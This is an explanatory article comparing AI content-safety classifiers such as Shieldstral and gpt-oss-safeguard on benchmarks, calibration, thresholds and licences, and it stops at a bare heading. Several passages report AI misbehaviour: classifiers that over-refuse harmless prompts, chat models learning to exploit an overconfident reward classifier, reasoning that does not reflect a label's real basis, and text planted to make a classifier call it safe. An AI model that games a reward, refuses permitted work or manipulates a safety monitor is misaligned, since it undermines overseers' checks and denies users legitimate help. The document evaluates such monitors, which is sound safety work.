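Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and doesn't write out its reasoning. Its input has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, one yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the text to judge, which an image can accompany. The model processes the input once and computes a score by comparing the logits of "yes" and "no", using the same formula as *ShieldGemma*.

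The main difference from *ShieldGemma* is the range of questions in training. Calvi and colleagues turned many public datasets into questions, so the datasets' categories no longer conflict. For example, the answer about suing a neighbour is correctly labelled "yes" for "Does this give specialised legal advice?" and "no" for "Does this encourage a crime?"

Some datasets also differ in strictness, and the instruction specifies which standard applies. Data on attempts to trick chat models came with strict instructions, general safety data with moderate ones, and answer-quality data with lenient ones. A developer can also ask the model to be strict, but the paper doesn't test how much this changes the score.

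Shieldstral's training set has about 54.1 million examples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated by a language model and 4.5 million with images. There are fewer different texts than examples, because Mistral paired the same text with several questions and made reworded copies of examples whose answer was "yes". Mistral also had a language model check the public labels and removed the examples where the model's label differed. This removes mistakes, but probably also some hard cases that people had labelled correctly.

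### Rewrites that break one rule but not its neighbour

Without the generated examples, the model could learn to answer "yes" whenever a text looks harmful, regardless of the question.

A language model makes each example from a harmless text and two similar categories. It rewrites the text to fit the first category but not the second, then writes a question about each category. Suppose the categories are animal cruelty and poaching, and the harmless text advises keeping a log of a dog's barking. The rewrite might advise hiding a sleeping pill in a sausage. The answer would then be "yes" to the question about cruelty and "no" to the one about poaching.

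Calvi and colleagues measured the effect on a validation set with its own list of categories:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public data and rewrites | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Final blend | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The rewrites doubled recall, but they also made the model output "yes" too often. The published accuracy figures imply that it did so for about half of the texts that should have got a "no". Mistral cut this rate to about one in eight by blending the parameters of the first two models with a small share of an ordinary chat model.

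The rate is this high partly because the test uses texts that break a closely related rule. These errors matter only to a service that forbids one kind of content and allows the other, such as one that forbids stalking but allows security advice. Services like this are the ones that need custom rules.

### Whether Shieldstral can score helpfulness

A developer can use Shieldstral to score whether an answer does what the user wanted, but Mistral has not published evidence that these scores are accurate. The benchmarks in the paper cover only harm and refusals.

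The training data include datasets on answer quality, and some of the instructions describe the task as quality assessment, which suggests that the model has had some training in judging answers. But the paper says the lenient standard for these data flags only clearly harmful content, so Mistral may have used some of them mainly as a source of harmless text. The paper doesn't show any of the questions paired with these data or report what share of the training data they make up.

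The evidence on refusals is much better. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, gives Shieldstral an F1 of 90.3% on WildGuard's test set, compared with 93.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Both models scored higher than WildGuard. But refusal is only a partial measure of helpfulness, and OpenAI doesn't report a helpfulness test for gpt-oss-safeguard either.

A developer could test Shieldstral on the BeaverTails helpfulness rankings by checking how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. The annotators often disagreed on these rankings, so even a good scorer would fall well short of 100%.

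### One answer under two policies

Suppose a developer writes these two policies:

- Harm: "An answer breaks this rule if it explains or encourages a way to injure, drug or kill an animal. Warning against doing so does not break it."
- Helpfulness: "An answer meets this rule if it gives the user what the prompt asks for, in enough detail to act on. Ignore whether it is safe or legal. Refusals and general remarks do not meet it."

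The prompt is again the question about the neighbour's barking dog, and the answer is "Put a sleeping pill in a sausage and throw it over the fence." Shieldstral takes each policy as a question, such as "Does this answer explain or encourage a way to injure, drug or kill an animal?", and the policy's exceptions go in the instruction. Mistral advises asking about one policy at a time, so checking the answer against both policies takes two passes.

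If the harm question gives logits of 4.0 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", the score is $1/(1+e^{-3.9})$, or about 0.98. If the helpfulness question gives 2.7 and 0.5, the score is $1/(1+e^{-2.2})$, or about 0.90. The answer is both harmful and helpful. The table adds three other answers, again with invented scores.

| Answer | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "Put a sleeping pill in a sausage and throw it over the fence." | 0.98 | 0.90 |
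| "Keep a log for a week, show it to your neighbour, and take it to the council if nothing changes." | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| "There are many ways to deal with noise, and the best one depends on your situation." | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An application could reject every answer with a harm score above 0.5 and show the most helpful of the rest. Vague replies get low helpfulness scores, so the application would also be less likely to show them.

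With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer would supply the same policies and get two labels with reasons. The model might write that the answer breaks the harmlessness rule because it tells the user to drug the dog, but meets the helpfulness rule because the user could follow it. To rank two answers that both meet the helpfulness rule, the developer would have to define several grades of helpfulness in the policy.

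### Mistral's comparison

Mistral compared Shieldstral with other classifiers on public text benchmarks and on a new test of unfamiliar rules. The Decoder gives these average F1 scores from Mistral's charts:

| Classifier | Parameters | Public text benchmarks | Unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | 84.9% | 94.1% |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8 billion | 84.0% | not given |
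| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | 83.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 69.1% | not given |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 classifier also accepts a custom policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a mode in which the classifier explains its reasoning before giving a label. Mistral turned this mode on only for the unfamiliar rules.

Mistral ran all the tests itself, but it doesn't seem to have put its main competitor, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, at a disadvantage. It measured that model at 84.0% on OpenAI's 2022 test set and 79.8% on ToxicChat, close to the 82.9% and 79.9% that OpenAI had reported.

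The two models tie overall on the public benchmarks, but their scores differ widely on individual datasets. Shieldstral led gpt-oss-safeguard by 12 points on answers from Nvidia's second Aegis dataset and trailed it by almost 14 on prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual set. On Indonesian prompts, Shieldstral scored 55.5% and gpt-oss-safeguard 78.5%. Mistral kept the test items out of training but trained Shieldstral on public safety datasets, which may include other items from the same benchmarks. Such overlap would help Shieldstral most on sets like Aegis.

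To test classifiers on unfamiliar rules, Mistral wrote a separate list of 52 narrow categories and used different language models to generate the texts. Each question comes with texts that match it and texts that fall under a similar category. A classifier that flags every harmful text therefore does badly, with an F1 of about 67% if half the texts match. Qwen3Guard-8B scored close to that on most of the broad categories.

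But most of the rules are new only in their wording and grouping, since they cover violence, phishing, drugs and other subjects that also appear in the training data. None of the rules resembles the gaming forum's rule about cheating, and none permits something that most classifiers would flag. The texts also come from the same kind of rewriting as Shieldstral's training data, which should favour Shieldstral. Both reasoning models still did better, which is fairly good evidence that they follow rules better.

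It is less clear how much of the lead comes from reasoning. Calvi and colleagues attribute gpt-oss-safeguard's result to its reasoning, larger size and separate prompt for each category. Nemotron 3.5, which also reasons but is close to Shieldstral in size, led by only half a point. Running Nemotron on these rules with reasoning turned off would help separate the causes.

### Delay, and several scores in one pass

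A model that reasons must write a passage before giving a label, while Shieldstral needs only one token. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) reports that classifiers that generate text take seconds per check, which is too slow for live chat. Shieldstral avoids most of that delay but, like *ShieldGemma*, needs a separate pass for each rule. A developer can instead list all the rules in the instruction and ask whether the text is unsafe, but then gets only one score for all of them.

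PolicyLM-1.7B, which the moderation company Musubi released on 6 October 2026, reads a policy and scores several categories from 0 to 1 in a single pass. Musubi says the 1.7-billion-parameter model takes less than 50 milliseconds, according to Cadena 3's *Musubi lanza un modelo de decisión AI para moderación de contenido*. The two example policies could in principle be two of its categories, so one pass would give both a harm score and a helpfulness score. But Musubi trained PolicyLM for content moderation, so its helpfulness scores would need the same kind of test as Shieldstral's.

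Microsoft-Decision-1 is a similar model that Microsoft designed for a wider range of judgements. It can grade a chatbot's answers against a written list of criteria, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026). In Microsoft's own test on chat answers, it was 100 times faster than GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and its results were "competitive". This suggests that one pass may be enough to judge the quality of an answer, although "competitive" results could still be noticeably less accurate.

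### When the reasoning doesn't explain the label

Developers can read gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning to find out why it flagged a text, which is a major attraction of the model. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. OpenAI didn't directly reward or penalize the reasoning during training, partly because it wants to study how the models reach their decisions. This avoids teaching the model to write reasoning that merely looks good, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is accurate.

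If the model cites a clause of the policy as its reason for flagging a text, a developer can check that reason by deleting the clause and running the text again. If the label stays the same and no other clause applies, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

The text under review can also contain instructions, such as a request to label it safe. OpenAI tested a related weakness with user messages meant to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.51 out of 1 for resisting, compared with 0.64 for plain gpt-oss-20b. The test used a chat setting, so the result may not carry over to classification, but the extra training evidently didn't make the model harder to manipulate.

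### Badly written policies

A classifier that follows its policy closely will also repeat the policy's mistakes. Suppose the developer's harm policy forbids answers that "mention" drugging or killing an animal, rather than only those that "explain or encourage" it. The classifier would probably flag "Don't poison the dog. It's cruel and illegal", even though this is the answer the developer most wants users to see.

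Broad rules can also be too ambiguous. In Mistral's test, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 90.1% on hate speech and 94.5% on discrimination, but only 65.0% on "group attacks", the broader category that contains both, where Shieldstral scored 93.9%. Perhaps gpt-oss-safeguard applied the category differently than Mistral intended. *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026), a workshop notice from ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes open safety tools, points out that two reasonable people may also read the same policy differently.

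The usual remedy is to find the errors and revise the policy. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) describes a classifier that his company's system produced in about an hour to detect requests to undress real people in photos. He says he hadn't tried it on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse there, but argues that an operator could fix any gaps by editing the policy. His company sells this kind of system, but the speed is plausible because nobody has to retrain a model.

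But a developer can find the errors only by testing the policy on labelled examples. A few hundred may be enough, while training a good classifier takes tens of thousands. Some should be harmless answers that look harmful, such as the warning about poisoning the dog. The developer also has to set some examples aside while revising the policy, because a policy revised until it handles one set perfectly may do worse on new texts.

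## How the released classifiers perform when others test them

Most published scores for moderation classifiers come from their developers, who choose the test sets and know how to get the best results from their own models. In 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a broader comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Artificial Analysis made it in partnership with Nvidia, which publishes several of the classifiers tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently.

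The classifiers included Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's moderation service and several Nvidia models. Each classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets.

| Test set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's test set | 1,699 | synthetic and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
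| XSTest | 450 | 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful ones |

Artificial Analysis measured F1, recall, the share of harmless prompts allowed, and delay. It found no single best classifier, because some catch more harmful prompts but also block more harmless ones. For classifiers that read a policy, it wrote one broad policy for each input format, so these classifiers' results also depend on how good that policy is. It measured delay with one request at a time, which doesn't show how a classifier performs with many users at once.

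The headline score is the average of the three F1 scores, which depend heavily on how common harm is in each dataset. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on every dataset would have an F1 of about 92% on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are harmful, but only about 70% on ToxicChat, where harmful prompts are rarer. A low score on ToxicChat therefore doesn't necessarily mean a classifier is bad at classifying real users' prompts.

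### Prompts and answers

The comparison covers only prompts, even though WildGuard's test set also contains answers. A classifier that judges prompts well can be much worse at judging answers.

Wu and colleagues tested both in *TRACE*, along with the reasoning that some chat models write before they answer. They took 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from a collection of attacks and a collection of real conversations, and had four chat models respond. This gave 5,000 combinations of prompt, reasoning and answer. The table shows F1 for eight of the 18 classifiers they tested:

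| Classifier | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 8 billion parameters | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 73.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
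| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 60.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% |

On prompts, WildGuard is only two points behind Qwen3Guard-8B. On answers, it is 14 points behind.

A classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 73% on prompts and 62% on answers, because about 57% of the prompts and 45% of the answers are harmful. Llama Guard 4 scores below this on prompts and barely above it on answers. It could still be more useful than such a classifier, since an application that blocked every prompt would be useless.

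Three language models labelled the data by majority vote, and people intervened only when none of the models in the majority had quoted a passage that appeared in the text. One of the three is a Qwen model, and Qwen models also labelled Qwen3Guard's training data, so the labels may favour that classifier slightly.

How well a classifier performs on answers also depends on which chat model wrote them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested Llama Guard 3 on answers from ten chat models. Its F1 ranged from 60% on answers from Llama 2 to 91% on answers from Starling. Some of this range may come from how often each chat model gives harmful answers, but a developer still can't assume a published score applies to another chat model.

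### Why the rankings change

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 classifiers on 79,331 texts. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 84% of the harmful texts, while Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed up to 75%. On *TRACE*, however, gpt-oss-safeguard scored within two points of the same Qwen3Guard model on both prompts and answers. Its F1 of 87% on prompts means that it caught at least 77% of the harmful ones.

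Differences in what counts as harm could explain much of this. The larger comparison includes profanity and health misinformation, which many safety policies don't forbid. It also treats recall as the critical measure, which favours classifiers that flag more. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks more generally for often relying on improvised lists of harms and ignoring that the same category can mean different things in different fields.

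Classifiers also tend to do best on data from their own developers. Choi and colleagues, who built ExpGuard, also ran earlier classifiers on public test sets. These are some of their F1 scores for answers:

| Classifier | BeaverTails | HarmBench | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-Dam-7B | 89.9% | 58.4% | 72.2% | 63.4% |
| HarmBench's Mistral classifier | 75.1% | 86.8% | 56.9% | 60.1% |
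| WildGuard | 84.1% | 86.3% | 83.5% | 75.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.0% | 84.5% | 66.0% | 70.5% |

Beaver-Dam-7B beat every other classifier on BeaverTails, and HarmBench's own classifier did the same on HarmBench. On each other's data, they fell behind by 28 and 15 points, respectively. Each classifier had learned its own team's rules and style of prompt, which is enough to explain both results without cheating or shared test items.

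The labels are another problem. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets, including BeaverTails, ToxicChat and the WildGuard data, under one list of 15 harm categories. They call the result GuardZoo. Three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, labelled every item. The models agreed completely on 20,133 items, and people decided the other 12,327 (38%).

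Mo and colleagues don't report how many of the original labels changed. The 38% is the share of items on which the three models disagreed, including items that all three considered harmful but put in different categories. Some of those items may have kept their original safe-or-unsafe label, and the models may have agreed to overturn other labels without any person checking them. The figure shows that a large share of this material is hard to classify consistently, as the BeaverTails annotators had already found.

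GuardZoo also offers a test of what happens when training and test data come from the same sources. The researchers trained existing classifiers further on seven of the nine datasets, then tested them on unused items from those seven and on the two datasets they had held back, ToxicChat and OpenAI's. The table shows F1:

| Classifier | As released, seven sources | After training, seven sources | After training, two new sources |
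|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 80.2% | 91.3% | 36.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 75.6% | 90.9% | 65.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 69.9% | 90.5% | 66.1% |

After training, the three classifiers scored within a point of each other on familiar sources. On new sources they were up to 29 points apart, and the earlier leader came last. Harm is rare in ToxicChat, which lowers every classifier's F1, but this can't explain why Qwen3Guard-8B did so much worse than the other two on the same items. A developer who trains a classifier on public data and tests it only on more data from the same sources would miss these differences.

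### Harmless prompts and specialist language

Harmless text with alarming words remains a common cause of false alarms. Mozilla's AI company tested one of Nvidia's classifiers, a model with 4 billion parameters, and published the results in *Nemotron Content Safety*. The classifier had an F1 of 89% on WildGuard's data, about the same as WildGuard's own score. But it flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Such prompts are rare in ordinary use, so the classifier would probably block a typical user far less often. The documentation marks the result on the Aegis dataset as possibly contaminated because the classifier may have trained on that data.

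Specialist language causes the opposite mistake, because a harmful request can look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the field. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead investors. Their test set has 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law, and gave these F1 scores:

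| Classifier | Prompts | Answers | Medical answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 17.3% | 9.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% | 86.2% |

ExpGuard leads partly because the researchers made its training data in the same way as the test. OpenAI's score is near zero mostly because its categories cover little of this material.

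Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit by placing bets with several bookmakers, which the researchers say isn't always illegal. Another asks how to question potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints. A classifier that passes these prompts may simply be applying a narrower policy. Three language models made the initial labels. People with banking experience checked the finance labels and agreed closely with the models, but nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest.

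### Other languages, long conversations and agents

In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught far fewer harmful answers in other languages than in English. On *TRACE*, its F1 on prompts was also lower in Chinese (57%) than in English (69%), but the other 17 classifiers all scored at least slightly higher in Chinese. The Chinese prompts aren't translations of the English ones and may be easier, so this doesn't show that those classifiers understand Chinese better. Chinese is also one of the languages with the most training data, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifiers perform in languages with less.

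GuardBench, an independent leaderboard, has more than 30,000 prompts each in German, French, Italian and Spanish, but its answers are all in English. Developers therefore can't use it to test how well a classifier checks chatbot answers in those four languages.

There is much less evidence about long conversations. Pham and colleagues plotted the smallest Qwen3Guard's internal representations of different texts. Safe and harmful texts were fairly well separated for single prompts and answers but mixed together for conversations with several turns. This suggests the classifier would make more mistakes on multi-turn conversations, but the researchers give no F1 scores for them.

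Most classifiers judge a chat model's reasoning less accurately than its answers. In one example from *TRACE*, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The chat model refuses, but its reasoning describes several ways to do it. An application that shows the reasoning to users would therefore need to check it separately. Wu and colleagues also asked the classifiers to quote the passage that justified each label. Even the best classifier's quotations matched the annotated passages poorly, with word-level F1 scores of 12% to 15%, so developers can't rely on them to find the harmful part of a text.

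The classifiers do worst on records of agents, which mix messages with tool calls. On ATBench, a test of such records, Pham and colleagues measured an F1 of 7.3% for Llama Guard 3 and 9.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 8.3%, so a larger model didn't help. These classifiers probably missed nearly all the harmful records. GPT-5.2, a general language model, scored 66.5%, and AgentDoG-4B, a classifier built for agents, scored 71.1%. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were designed for prompts and answers, so the test mainly shows that they need further training before developers use them for agents.

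Classifiers also become less reliable when people deliberately try to evade them.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Among texts that it scores at 0.8, about 80% should be harmful. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the texts into $M$ groups by the classifier's confidence in its label, which is 0.8 for a harm score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and then compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

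$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of texts in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 600 texts with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 80% right, and labels another 400 with a confidence of 0.70 and gets 65% right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$, or 11%.

Liu and colleagues measured nine classifiers' calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, and regard anything above 10% as poor. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%, but its error ranged from 4.4% on the SimpleSafetyTests set to 33.8% on OpenAI's test set. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on answers. The main fault was overconfidence. On WildGuard's test prompts, both classifiers gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%, including many wrong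 ones.

Newer classifiers can do better on familiar kinds of text. Pham and colleagues measured errors of 2% to 9% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on eight ordinary tests of prompts and answers, but 40% to 49% on agent records and custom policies. The classifier's confidence therefore gives little warning that the text is unfamiliar.

Poor calibration matters less if the developer can choose a threshold using labelled examples from the application. Only the order of the scores matters then, so a threshold of 0.97 can work as well as one of 0.5. Poor calibration matters more if the developer treats the score as a probability, for instance by blocking everything above 0.9 and sending scores between 0.5 and 0.9 to a person. An overconfident classifier would send few of its mistakes to that person.

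Even a score that is perfectly calibrated on a test set can overstate the chance of harm when harmful texts are rarer in real use. Suppose half the texts in a test set are harmful, and 80% of those that score 0.8 are harmful, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 0.5% of texts in real use are harmful, and harmful and harmless texts otherwise look the same as in the test, the odds fall to 4 to 199, so only about 2% of texts that score 0.8 are harmful.

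Overconfidence also makes a score less useful as a reward, because small improvements in an answer barely change the score. When a classifier confidently rates a bad answer as good, that answer gets nearly the full reward, so a chat model trained on the score is more likely to learn to exploit the mistake.

One remedy is temperature scaling, which uses labelled data to choose the temperature $T$, the number that divides the logits in the *ShieldGemma* formula. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it corrects confidence without making the classifier better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Liu and colleagues found that it helped most with answers. For prompts, they had better results from contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures how strongly the classifier favours one label when the input has no content, and corrects for that.

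### Thresholds set for perfect recall

A developer who can't accept any missed harm might lower the threshold until the classifier catches every harmful text in a test. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, show the possible drawbacks. They trained three classifiers of their own, based on the older language models BERT and GPT-2 and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. They compared a threshold that balances the two kinds of error with the highest threshold that catches every toxic text. The counts of flagged texts can be calculated from their precision and recall figures.

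| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Toxic / harmless texts flagged | Perfect-recall threshold | Toxic / harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 / 6 | 0.13 | 100 / 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 / 25 | 0.15 | 100 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 100 / 3 | 0.80 | 100 / 3 |

The BERT classifier had to flag 53 more harmless texts to catch the last 14 toxic ones. The Llama classifier missed none of 100 toxic texts and seems to avoid this trade-off, though its true miss rate could be as high as about 3%. The researchers also ran the classifiers on 10,000 toxic texts, and each classifier scored some of them between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold in the table. A threshold low enough to catch those texts would probably flag almost everything.

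The researchers also looked for a mathematical guarantee that covers more than the tested texts. Each classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The method draws a box around the lists for known toxic texts, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each number. If $w_i$ are the weights and $b$ is a constant, the lowest possible sum in the box is

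$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b$$

Higher sums always give higher scores, so if the lowest sum in the box scores above the threshold, the classifier catches every point in the box. Suppose there are two numbers, one between 1 and 3 with a weight of 2 and the other between 0 and 4 with a weight of −1, and $b$ is zero. The lowest sum is $2 - 4 = -2$, which gives a score of about 0.12, so the box fails at a threshold of 0.5.

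All three classifiers failed at both thresholds, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. A failure doesn't always mean that a real text can get past the classifier, because a box can include combinations of numbers that no text produces. But some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored below the thresholds, so the classifiers were bound to fail on a single box around all of them.

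Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with smooth probability distributions fitted to the toxic texts. At the balanced threshold, BERT would catch an estimated 55% of texts drawn from those distributions, GPT-2 90% and Llama 80%. At the perfect-recall threshold, BERT's estimate rises to 100%, but this applies only to the fitted distribution. Some of the real toxic texts still scored below BERT's threshold of 0.13.

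## What developers publish, on what terms, and what others have built with it

Because Meta and Qwen published their models' weights, Liu and colleagues could measure Llama Guard's calibration and Mo and colleagues could retrain Qwen3Guard. The developers of OpenChatKit, BeaverTails, WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral also published their weights. The releases differ much more in what outsiders can learn about the training data and in what the licences allow.

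The last column of the table covers using a classifier's labels or scores to train another model, for example as a reward.

| Classifier | Training data | Can outsiders repeat the developer's tests? | Licence | Commercial use | Training other models on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-JT-Moderation-6B (OpenChatKit) | published | Together reported none | Apache 2.0 | yes | yes |
| Beaver-Dam-7B (BeaverTails) | published | mostly | non-commercial | no | non-commercial only |
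| Llama Guard, first version | not published | two test sets of three | Llama 2 licence | yes, except for the largest companies | only Llama 2 models |
| WildGuard | published, with conditions | yes | Apache 2.0 | yes | yes |
| Qwen3Guard | not published | mostly | Apache 2.0 | yes | yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | not published | two test sets of three | Apache 2.0 | yes | yes |

OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss-safeguard, according to ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. This standard software licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notices, and it doesn't limit what people do with a model's output. For WildGuard, users must also accept the Allen Institute's guidelines on responsible use before downloading the weights or data.

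The Peking University group released BeaverTails under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Beaver-Dam-7B has the same restriction, for the additional reason that it is a version of the first LLaMA, which Meta licensed only for research. It is less clear whether the restriction covers a classifier that a company trains itself on BeaverTails, because lawyers disagree about whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data.

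Meta's licences allow most commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users have to ask for permission. The restriction on using a model's output is a bigger obstacle for training. The Llama 2 licence forbids using the output to improve any language model outside the Llama 2 family, so a company that used the first Llama Guard to reward a Qwen chat model for safe answers would probably break it. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed such training if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Meta's terms for Llama 4 also deny companies based in the European Union the rights to models that accept images, including Llama Guard 4.

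Most of Shieldstral's training examples came from public text datasets, so outsiders can examine many of them. A company that wants to build on Shieldstral should check both the licence on the model card and the terms of those datasets.

### Classifiers built from earlier releases

Nvidia made Aegis-Guard by training the first Llama Guard on its own labelled conversations. Annotators labelled some texts "needs caution" when they couldn't clearly call them safe or unsafe. Nvidia trained a strict version that treats these texts as unsafe and a permissive version that treats them as safe. This probably explains why the strict version refused far more harmless prompts in WildGuard's comparison.

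To build an Arabic classifier, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (*FanarGuard*, 2025) collected prompts and answers from several public datasets, including BeaverTails and WildGuard's training data, and translated them into Arabic. They used Google Translate because language models often refuse to translate harmful text. Before they balanced the data, BeaverTails supplied about 40% of the 754,000 safety examples and WildGuard about 10%.

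FanarGuard gives each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for how well it fits Arab and Middle Eastern norms. For example, an answer that calls frog meat a safe delicacy breaks no ordinary safety rule but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. The application can set a separate threshold for each score.

Neither of the two scores measures whether an answer is useful. They overlap because the instructions for judging harmlessness also mention Arab culture and Islamic values, so an answer that goes against those values can lose points on both.

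Fatehkia and colleagues compared FanarGuard with other classifiers on five public test sets in English and in Arabic translation:

| Classifier | Parameters | Average F1, English | Average F1, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 81% | 76% |
| PolyGuard, Ministral version | 8 billion | 79% | 83% |
| FanarGuard, Gemma version | 2 billion | 84% | 82% |

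WildGuard's F1 fell by 29 points in Arabic, while FanarGuard, a much smaller classifier trained partly on translated WildGuard data, lost only two. Three of the five test sets come from the groups behind BeaverTails and WildGuard, which should favour FanarGuard. But FanarGuard also beat WildGuard in Arabic on the other two, by 77% to 64% on HarmBench and 88% to 58% on XSTest.

The researchers had three people rate the cultural fit of 1,448 answers. The 4-billion-parameter FanarGuard differed from their average rating by a mean of 0.79 points, while each person differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. The researchers conclude that the classifier agrees with people better than people agree with each other. This comparison favors the classifier, because an average of three ratings is less noisy than an average of two.

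A rough correction is possible using the squared errors, which were 1.12 for FanarGuard and 1.29 for the annotators. Suppose each annotator's rating equals a correct value plus an independent error with variance $v$. The expected squared difference between one annotator's rating and the average of two others is $v + v/2$, so $v = 1.29/1.5 = 0.86$. The average of three ratings has an error variance of $0.86/3 \approx 0.29$, which leaves $1.12 - 0.29 = 0.83$ for FanarGuard. On these assumptions, FanarGuard is about as accurate as one annotator. Its intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was lower than the annotators' (0.54 against 0.64).

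ExpGuard, the classifier for financial, medical and legal text, also depends on earlier releases. Of its 56,653 training examples, 36,746 come from general sources, including Anthropic's preference data and Nvidia's second Aegis dataset. Choi and colleagues also took real prompts from public chat logs and used labels from OpenAI's moderation service to balance harmful and harmless ones. They released their code, data and model.

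FanarGuard and ExpGuard both reused existing texts but replaced the original labels with new ones from language models, so they did not simply copy earlier annotators' mistakes. FanarGuard was still trained on answers that Alpaca-7B wrote in 2023, and if OpenAI's service missed some kind of harmful prompt, ExpGuard's sample of real prompts may contain too few of that kind.

### Chat models trained with another group's classifier

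Qwen trained Qwen3-4B-SafeRL with its own classifier, Qwen3Guard, and two other groups have since used Qwen3Guard to train chat models. Loye and colleagues halved the average risk score of Qwen3-8B but made it slightly less accurate at using tools, and the same reward made GLM-4.7-Flash useless. Wang and colleagues' chat models gave more safe answers but also wrongly refused more requests, on average across four of the five refusal tests.

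In both cases the researchers could run the classifier on their own computers, which matters in training. If a chat model writes eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, one pass over the prompts requires 80,000 scores. A free service with a rate limit could slow this down considerably, and if the service updated its model partway through training, the reward would change.

### Open scorers for helpfulness

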